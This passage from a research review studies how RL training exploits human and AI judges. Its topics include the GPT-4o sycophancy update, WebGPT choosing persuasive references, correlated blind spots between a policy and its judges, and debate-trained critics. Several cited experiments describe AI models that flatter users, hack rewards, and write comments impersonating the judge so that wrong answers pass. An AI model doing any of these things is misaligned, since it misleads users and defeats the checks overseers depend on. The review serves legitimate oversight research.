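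### What survives the critique

The critique gives no reason to doubt the reading reviewers' verdicts. Training did produce wrong answers that people accepted more often, but in conditions where the policy usually could not determine the correct answer and the reward could not distinguish it from a wrong one. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when a policy can increase its reward only by being more persuasive. It provides little evidence of how often this happens when developers train a policy that can read the material on verdicts from people who can read it too. In the corrected run, the policy could produce correct answers, and it learned to do so.

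The control complicates the critics' explanation, because training on correctness improved accuracy on the reading task as well. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn to choose better when rewarded for correctness. The reward model's inability to check answers might then have mattered more than the policy's lack of information.

The programming result holds up better. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues think this may have encouraged dense code, which could account for some of the loss of readability. It is a less natural explanation for wrong programs passing reviewers' tests. In the earlier version, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the programming experiment.

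The experiment's weaknesses are its small number of reviewers and its artificial reward. The two-test rule gave full marks to unreadable programs, whereas a real reviewer might reject a program they could not follow. A reward model trained on real verdicts could therefore have discouraged some of the habits that made errors hard to find. The result is evidence for amplification when people without AI assistance rely on a shallow check and training rewards that check. It does not establish what rate developers should expect from ordinary RLHF.

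### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One well-documented case involves users' feedback on a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more *sycophantic*, meaning eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* gives the example of a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet, which the model called "incredibly powerful". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

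OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to move.

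OpenAI reports that, before it released the update, its standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. No evaluation measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

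The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured almost the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the replies. A policy trained to please users should do well on such a test whether or not its advice is good. Casper and colleagues had warned about such overlap between training and evaluation in 2023. The testers' unease was more informative because it did not depend on whether users liked the replies.

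The episode shows that optimizing for approval can make a fault worse in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the developer's checks can miss it. It is weaker evidence about undetected errors in general. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures for sycophancy before and after, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new reward contributed. The fault also did not stay hidden for long, because within two days of the full release OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong.

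The reviewers here were also ordinary users without an AI assistant, rating replies to their own messages. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has misled people in real products, but distinguish this from training on paid annotators' judgments. Annotators follow instructions and usually have less reason to enjoy being agreed with. They may still miss errors, but probably for different reasons.

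### Training on AI-assisted human verdicts

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on AI-assisted human verdicts and then measured whether the remaining errors had shifted toward those that the human and the AI miss together. Two OpenAI projects from 2021 come closest. Both trained models on choices people made with a model's help, but tested the results in other ways.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, wanted a model that could summarise whole novels. Reviewers needed more than 12 hours to read a book, which was too long to do for every comparison. The researchers split each book into about 200 short passages. A model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book.

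At the lowest level, reviewers compared summaries with the original text. At every higher level, they saw only the model's earlier summaries, in which the model had already found and condensed the evidence, as an assistant would. Making comparisons this way was more than 50 times faster than reading the book.

This arrangement hides some errors from reviewers by design, because Wu and colleagues told them to judge each summary only against the text it was based on. If an earlier summary left out an important event or got it wrong, a reviewer higher up would see nothing wrong with a summary that repeated the mistake. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for instance, a character is asked for her hand in a dance. Given only a short passage, the model wrote that she was asked for her hand in marriage, and someone who later reads only that summary has no reason to doubt it.

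The researchers considered letting reviewers consult the original book when the summaries seemed confusing or contradictory. They thought this might reduce the build-up of errors, but left it for future work because the models of the time could not process enough text and it would have made the reviewers' task harder.

They did, however, run a good independent check, in which two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 in full and then rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. The readers gave the largest reinforcement-learning policies significantly higher ratings than a policy of the same size that had only imitated human-written summaries. Human summaries were still much better on average. Training on verdicts from assisted reviewers therefore seems to have produced real improvement, although the reinforcement-learning policies had also learned from more data.

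The readers rated full-book summaries much lower than reviewers rated the summaries at any individual step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. Some of those errors must have been invisible to reviewers who saw only summaries. But the same would happen with an untrained policy, so the gap does not show that training made such errors more common. The readers often found that the summaries confused characters or missed the point of the story. Counting these errors before and after training would have been more informative than overall ratings.

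Training on whole books, which relied on more layers of model-written summaries, worked no better than training on the opening part of each book. The final policy trained on whole books was noticeably worse than an earlier one of the same size. Amplification might explain these results, but the policy got worse at every level, including the lowest, where reviewers had the original text. The researchers could not explain this decline and did not rule out a bug. They also found that reviewers agreed with each other less when working from less coherent summaries, so some of the later verdicts may have been less reliable.

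The policy in the second project supplied the evidence for its own answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. While browsing, the model saved extracts from web pages as references. Reviewers then compared two answers, each with its own references, so they did not have to research every question themselves, which can be difficult even with a search engine.

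Good references make false claims easier to catch, but the policy chose which references reviewers saw. Nakano and colleagues recognised that this rewards the policy for choosing sources that reviewers find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. A reviewer who checks only whether the extracts support the answer will not notice what the policy left out. In the later study by Wen and colleagues, the trained reading policies similarly quoted real passages to support wrong answers.

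The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons. Reviewers preferred its answers 68% of the time over those of the model trained only to imitate people, and 56% of the time over those of the human demonstrators. These figures measure approval rather than correctness, since the reviewers again relied on the references.

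Nakano and colleagues tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best model's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, which was better than GPT-3. But GPT-3 had no web browser, so the improvement could have come from better information as much as from selection by reviewers' preferences. A fairer comparison would have tested the browsing model on the same questions before and after that selection.

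## When the assistant and the trained model are alike

In both of OpenAI's 2021 projects, the reviewers' help came from the model being trained. Later assistants have often been closely related to the model they check. Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write summaries and to criticise them, and Jain and colleagues used Gemini to check Gemini. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the critic shares the policy's weights.

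An assistant related to the trained model has much of the same knowledge, which should help it follow the model's work, but it may also have the same gaps. The evidence on this comes from AI judges and reward models. None of the experiments below gave a human reviewer an assistant.

### Where the likeness comes from

Two models can make the same mistake because they learned from the same text. If most tutorials on opening files safely leave out symbolic links, a model trained on them will tend to write code that doesn't handle those links safely. An assistant from another developer will tend to accept that code if it learned from the same tutorials, so choosing a different developer does little to prevent the problem.

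Models are more closely tied when they start from the same weights. Developers often build several models by further training a single one, and those models still share whatever the further training didn't change. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. A Llama model that handles images and the text-only Llama model it appears to build on gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 99.9% for a model from Google and one from the company Writer, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two, so outsiders can't always tell which models are related.

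A model trained on another model's text can also pick up that model's habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this sways AI judges in *Preference Leakage*. They trained small student models on answers written by a teacher model, either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had AI judges rate the students' answers. Their score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under the judge related to its teacher exceeds its average win rate under both judges. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under the related judge and 40% under the other, its average is 50% and the score is 20%.

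| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

Copying another model's text created a much stronger bias than sharing its brand, and the bias persisted through a second generation of copying. When students learned from the teacher's preferences between answers instead of its text, the bias score was only 5.2%. These comparisons used one student model and one pair of teachers. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the pair, the score was close to zero, but it doesn't measure a bias that both judges share.

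The remaining source of shared blind spots is similar human feedback. If the policy's raters and the assistant's raters overlook the same things, their feedback trains neither model to notice them. This source is hard to separate from the others because companies rarely disclose what their models were trained on.

### Why likeness counts twice

How often an error gets past a team depends on how often the policy makes it and how often the team misses it. Both rates can be higher when the assistant and the policy are alike, because a shared gap in knowledge leads the policy to make the error and the assistant to judge it plausible.

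Suppose a policy makes error A in 8% of its outputs and error B in 2%. An assistant that resembles the policy misses 80% of A and 20% of B, while an unrelated assistant misses 20% of A and 80% of B. On a test with equal numbers of both errors, each assistant misses half, so they look equally good. On this policy's outputs, the similar assistant misses errors in 6.8% and the unrelated one in 3.2%.

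The hard-task example shows how such a difference would affect the trained policy. Before training, 20% of the policy's outputs had a non-obvious error, and the assistant could expose 15 of those 20 percentage points. Suppose an assistant from the policy's own family can expose only 5. The other 15 are then in the joint blind spot. With the same approval rates and drift penalty as before (b = 0.25), the formula for the trained policy gives these results.

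| Points of non-obvious error that the assistant exposes | Correct after training | Non-obvious errors the team usually accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | 33.5% | 54.8% |
| 5 (same family) | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| 10 | 45.1% | 36.9% |
| 15 (original example) | 54.6% | 22.3% |

The same-family assistant is still better than none, but it raises accuracy less than a quarter as much as the original assistant did. Stronger training could also do more harm. The policy now starts with 15 jointly missed errors for every 10 correct outputs, so these errors could grow to 60% of all outputs without becoming more common relative to correct ones. In the original example, the limit was a third.

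An assistant that finds an error plausible may also endorse it. If its endorsement raises the team's approval rate for jointly missed errors from 90% to 97%, only 33.4% of the trained policy's outputs are correct, and the assistant no longer helps.

The numbers in this example are invented, and a same-family assistant might expose 14 points rather than 5. The size of the problem depends on how much models' mistakes overlap.

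### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared the published answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same family were more likely to give matching wrong answers, though the effect was perhaps smaller than one might expect. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of matching wrong answers, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they shared neither a developer nor an architecture. On the smaller leaderboard, raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation added 5.5 points, while sharing a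 developer added only 2.2.

These rates differ from an error correlation because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. They still matter for an assistant, which may object to the policy's wrong answer if its own answer is wrong in a different way, but will accept it if both have made the same mistake.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

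CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For each question, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If they put average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the correct option, and every question has k options, then

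expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them if the models were unrelated. If they agree on 75%, their CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means that they always agree.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate groups had clearly higher CAPA, meaning their mistakes were more alike. Harder questions explained little of this. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that similar feedback makes models alike, although such training often also uses text from other models. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, a developer that uses a rival's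 best model as an assistant gets less diversity than it would have a few years ago.

### Judges' favour for models like themselves

Earlier research cited by Li and colleagues found that AI judges can recognise their own writing and tend to prefer it. One precaution is to use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether that is enough, using 8,707 questions that made sense with or without answer options. They measured how similar the models were on the multiple-choice version. Then 39 models answered the version without options, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct answer.

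Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble an accurate judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

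Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for other models. The key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially models related to it, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong where the judge was mistaken.

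A judge's preference for similar models can come from style rather than a failure to see errors, as did much of the bias that Li and colleagues measured. When they had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. But style can still affect what training selects. In the worked example, correct outputs had only a five-point lead in approval over jointly missed errors, and a judge's preference for familiar phrasing could easily cancel that lead.

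Goel and colleagues also found that similarity can limit what a model learns from another's labels. They trained larger models (the students) on labels from smaller ones (the supervisors), for 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The student was usually better than its supervisor after training, and it improved more on tasks where the two were less alike beforehand. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. On questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time. Some of the supervisor's distinct knowledge had therefore passed to the student.

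Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. To show that similarity itself causes the effect, researchers would have to make a model less similar without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

### Why a different family may barely help

If models from the same family share mistakes, pairing models from different families should reduce the number of errors that both miss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 models from five families. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to get each model's true-or-false verdicts on the same fixed set of claims.

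With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. Yet same-family pairs jointly accepted only slightly more false claims than mixed pairs (9.8% versus 8.9%). With another kind of probe, the correlation was again lower for mixed pairs (0.35 versus 0.42), but they jointly accepted slightly more false claims than same-family pairs (8.9% versus 8.4%).

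This follows from the formula for the joint miss rate, which multiplies the two judges' miss rates and adds a term for their correlation. A less correlated second judge may therefore not help if it is also less accurate. If two judges each miss 20% of false claims, both miss 9.8% when their correlation is 0.36 and 8.2% when it is 0.26. But if the less correlated judge misses 26% instead of 20%, the joint rate is back at 9.8%.

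Gorbett and colleagues found a difference in accuracy of this kind. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in mixed pairs. They were also less accurate than average, and leaving them out removed the difference in accuracy. Mixed pairs still did about one point better with one kind of probe and no better with the other. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

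Probes also shared fewer errors than the models' written verdicts because they were more accurate. After the researchers adjusted the written verdicts to accept claims as often as the probes did, two models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims in writing and 9.1% by probe. The product of their miss rates was 9.3% in writing and 5.4% by probe, while the correlation term was nearly the same.

This experiment tests only half of the double effect. The models judged claims from standard datasets, so no policy could make its own typical errors. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's outputs. Their result is good evidence that using an assistant of a different brand doesn't guarantee a smaller blind spot, but much weaker evidence that models related to the policy make equally good assistants.

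### A lower bound on shared error without an answer key

Measuring a joint miss rate normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to get a minimum without that knowledge. They pair each claim with an opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. One claim might put 61 below 72, for example, and the other put it above. A judge that accepts both has certainly made a mistake. If two judges both accept both, they have certainly accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, and

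consistency floor ≤ joint miss rate

Suppose two judges assess 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the joint miss rate is 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4, at least one judge accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. Anyone who doesn't know which claim is true can't tell that verdict from a correct one. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no higher floor is possible without further assumptions, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair would leave every verdict unchanged.

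At first the floor seemed to catch 71–98% of shared errors in the written verdicts, depending on the dataset. But the models answered yes too readily, which produced many contradictions. After the researchers corrected for this, the floor caught 30–78%. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but the floor could establish only 2–11%.

The floor is probably least informative about the errors that matter most here. A judge that never considers symbolic links will accept the claim that the file-opening function blocks every outside file, and will reject the claim that some outside file gets through. These answers are consistent, so two such judges would have a floor of zero even though both miss the hole every time.

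### Panels of judges and reward models

A developer could also use several judges and hope that their mistakes cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the truth. The average error correlation between two judges was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation c, a standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent votes that would be worth as much:

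effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges at the same correlation would never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Sharing a developer again explained little of the correlation. Pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, but the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60.

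Kohli estimates that panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on similar tasks. This suggests that a human reviewer could add more independence to a team than another AI judge would. But the comparison favours people, because a majority vote of people determined the correct answers, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

Earlier work on reward models tested the effect of shared starting weights more directly, and with training. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. They trained the reward models for summaries and chat replies on human preferences.

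On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. Differences appeared when the researchers used one of them to pick the best of many outputs. Models from the same pretraining run as that one also rated its picks too highly, while models from other runs rated them clearly lower. Models from the same run shared some faults because they had started from the same weights, and choosing the highest-rated output favored outputs whose ratings those faults had inflated.

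Combining reward models from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than combining models from the same run. On summaries, policies that used the mixed ensemble beat the starting policy 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single run and 85.3% for one reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same human preferences judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' faults, but a separate AI judge gave broadly similar results.

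Even the mixed ensemble kept the faults its members shared. Policies trained on it wrote roughly 50% of their chat replies as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data, and their summaries doubled in length. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training greatly exaggerated that preference. They had shown no preference for lists, so the reward models must have acquired that bias in some other way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble averages out its members' independent errors, but the policy it trains still follows whatever bias they share.

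### A model trained on its own verdicts

Zhou's experiment is the most direct test of the case where the assistant and the trained model are as alike as possible, because the model trained on its own verdicts. The model, from the Qwen3 family, wrote four answers to each maths question and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted to the ones it had rejected. On the full set of test questions, the share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%.

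The reward caused this, rather than the training method. When Zhou used the same method to reward correct answers, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed.

Zhou showed the policy's wrong answers to four other judges not used in training, and to a panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all did. If the policy had only found a quirk of its own judge, other models should have kept rejecting these answers.

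| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of three families | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The miss rate rose for every judge, and it rose most for the model itself and its closest relative. This fits the idea that training finds errors that related models are especially likely to miss. But the results don't divide cleanly by model family. Gemma's miss rate started so high that it could not rise much, yet it rose by 65% of the maximum possible, a larger share than for either of the bigger Qwen models. Llama looks the most robust, but the share of correct answers it accepted also fell, from 75% to 65%, and by the end it was hardly better than the others at telling right answers from wrong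 ones.

The panel result in the table is also the mildest of three runs. Across the three, the panel's miss rate rose on average from 44% to 65%. Its members' errors were moderately correlated, at 0.29 to 0.38. In the run shown, they unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent.

Zhou then used the panel's verdict as the reward. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen model that was not on the panel rose from 56% to 85%. Yue and Vance's vote of five judges also failed to remove a shared mistake, and their judges too had tended to be wrong about the same answers.

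Using only the Llama judge as the reward limited the final gap between approval and accuracy to about 40 points, compared with 61 when the model judged itself. Both figures come from a smaller set of 128 questions. An unrelated judge may be harder to exploit, or Llama may have accepted fewer wrong answers from the start, and Zhou's design can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Making the judge answer first

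The judge in these experiments answered 93% of the questions correctly when it worked alone with reasoning switched on. It accepted wrong answers because it saw them before it had worked anything out, and a plausible solution swayed its reasoning. Telling it to recompute the answer and reject if unsure did little, as it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. The judge could see the policy's answer throughout. The miss rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked equally well on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

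A simple bound explains the improvement. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. So

miss rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

where the accuracy is for the questions that the policy got wrong. With 93% accuracy, the miss rate can't exceed 7%. The actual rate was lower still because the judge's occasional mistakes seldom matched the policy's. A rate of 71.9% is far above the bound, which shows that the judge told to recompute wasn't reaching its answers independently.

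The method also worked as a reward. When the policy trained on verdicts from a judge that solved each question without seeing its answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. In a repeat with a Gemma policy and a Qwen judge, the miss rate stayed around 0.5%. The method stopped the policy from exploiting the judge in both cases, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve. In the Gemma repeat, some of the solving judge's advantage may have come from being able to write eight times as much text as the ordinary judge.

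All this depended on a judge much better than the policy, and only the judge was free to reason step by step. Developers usually need reviewers most where the policy is already doing its best, and a closely related judge is then likely to fail on many of the same questions. Suppose the judge can solve only 40% of the questions that the policy gets wrong, and its wrong answers match the policy's 60% of the time, the average that Kim and colleagues found on one leaderboard. It would accept 36% of the policy's errors even if it always answered the question before seeing the policy's answer.

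Zhou's tests on programming show the same dependence. A small Qwen model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and a judge picked the one it rated best. When an 8-billion-parameter judge had to write its own solution first, the gap between its approval rate and the programs' true success rate fell from 38 to 23 points. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which mostly failed to solve the problems, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

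Answering first also requires answers that can be compared. Whole numbers are easy to compare, but two correct programs may look nothing alike, and most of the work that people review has no single right answer. Answering first wouldn't expose the symbolic-link hole either. An assistant that overlooks symbolic links would write a function with the same hole, see that the policy's version works the same way, and approve it with more confidence than if it hadn't written its own.

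### The case for a similar assistant

An assistant that shares the policy's training may still be the best one available, because it can handle the same obscure libraries and follow the same long arguments. A weaker model from another family may have different blind spots, but it will have more of them. It can also mark correct work as wrong because it can't follow it. When Kim and colleagues used less accurate models as answer keys, those models similarly marked down better ones. In the worked example, false alarms like these were enough to make training select against correct outputs.

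Wang's experiments on grade-school maths give this argument some support. Wang used judges of similar size from three model families, each as the reward for the same small Qwen2.5 policy. The table gives each judge's skill before training, measured as the chance that it scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Skill | Wrong solutions accepted before training | After 100–150 steps |
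|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (same family) | 0.885 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% |

The judge from the same model family as the policy was the hardest to fool, but it was also the most skilled judge, and its skill is the more likely reason. Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, more skilled judges were generally harder to fool. Being from the policy's family did not protect the smaller Qwen judges, and the smallest ended up accepting 99% of wrong solutions.

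Zhou's programming tests support the same conclusion. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 45% of its own wrong programs. A larger Qwen model accepted only 26% of them, while an even larger Gemma model accepted 60%. Requiring all three to agree lowered the figure to 16%, so the less accurate judges still helped. If the three models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 7%.

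Gorbett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they looked for shared errors among claims that two models had both accepted. A detector that used both models' activations did no better than one that used a single model's. Ordinary truth probes of a more accurate type found the shared errors best, so in these experiments improving the probe helped more than adding a second model's activations.

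None of these studies varied the model family while holding skill constant, so they don't measure how much harm likeness does. If an assistant from the policy's family is much more capable than the alternatives, its extra skill probably outweighs the overlap in blind spots. Between two assistants of similar skill, the less related one is safer, because training will favour errors that the policy and the assistant share. A general benchmark can't show which case applies, since two assistants with equal scores can differ twofold on a particular policy's mistakes, as in the example with errors A and B. The relevant measure is how many of that policy's errors each assistant exposes to its user.

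## Training the critic against the model it checks

Most of the assistants and judges described so far did not change while the policy trained, so an error that got past them at the start could still get past them thousands of attempts later. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspect that strong optimization will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. They argue this in a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

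They added a critic that trains alongside the policy and earns reward when the judge rejects the policy's answer. Researchers call this kind of contest *debate*, after a 2018 proposal. All the training experiments below used AI judges. The studies below that used human judges did not train a policy on the judges' verdicts.

### How the blind spot moves

The equation that Strigini and colleagues used for X-ray readers also describes a judge who hears from a critic:

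miss rate = a × s + (1 − a) × d

Here *a* is the critic's miss rate for one kind of error, *s* is the judge's miss rate without a warning from the critic, and *d* is the judge's miss rate with one. If the critic is fixed, *a* stays the same throughout training.

Suppose s = 0.95, d = 0.2, and the critic overlooks the symbolic-link hole in 90% of the programs that have it. The miss rate is then 87.5%, and it falls to 35% if the critic learns to overlook the hole in only 20% of those programs. Training reinforces an error when it passes more often than the average answer to the same prompt. If the average answer passes half the time, training makes the hole more common before the critic improves and rarer afterwards.

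The critic also gets more practice at finding an error as that error becomes more common. When a flaw appears in one program out of a thousand, the critic has few chances to be rewarded for finding it, but it gets many more if training makes the flaw a hundred times more common. The policy is therefore rewarded for an error only while the critic cannot find it or cannot convince the judge. Once that error stops being rewarded, the policy may switch to another, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, but a critic that is still being trained can learn to find the new error too.

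Training the critic against the policy doesn't guarantee that the critic will keep up. It may need many examples before it recognises a new error, and the policy earns reward for the error in the meantime. The training also rewards the critic for every rejection, even when the answer is correct.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Earlier attempts to train debaters used a reading task with two possible answers and assigned each debater one to defend. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* did not find a significant improvement in judges' accuracy, while *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did. Neither measured whether a policy learned to produce better answers of its own.

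Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested that in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, wrote solutions to competition maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was kept fixed during training. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

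In the baseline, the judge read the policy's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic first read the solution and wrote a short critique, and the judge read both. If the policy received a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25. A third version rewarded the policy for matching the true answer, to show roughly how much training could achieve with a perfect judge. The other two versions used true answers only for evaluation.

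The researchers measured the quality of the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between "the judge accepts" and "the answer is correct":

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. For example, if a policy gets 700 of 1,000 answers right and the judge accepts 95% of those and 20% of the wrong ones, the MCC is 0.77. If the judge starts accepting 80% of the wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.23.

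Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily during training. The policy's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and true answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they overstated its statistical certainty by treating several answers to the same problem as independent. The researchers did three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers.

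The stability matters more in practice because a developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked. If accuracy declines after the peak, training will probably produce a worse policy than these figures suggest. But debate took more training steps to reach its peak, partly because half of each batch went to training the critic.

In the baseline, the policy learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, the policy did not develop these habits, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

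These results show that the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones, but they do not show which errors survived. MCC combines misses with false alarms and treats all wrong answers alike, so the judge could become better at catching common errors and worse at catching a few rare ones without a visible change in the score.

### Why shared weights need not defeat the critic

The critic and policy in this experiment were the same model with different prompts, and training in either role updated the same weights. The critic was therefore as similar to the policy as an assistant can be, which should be a disadvantage if they share gaps in knowledge.

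Models can accept errors they are able to detect. The judge in Zhou's experiment could solve 93% of the questions on its own, yet it accepted most of the wrong answers it read. A critic rewarded for rejections has an incentive to use such knowledge against the answer, whereas an assistant whose reward doesn't depend on the verdict may follow the policy's reasoning.

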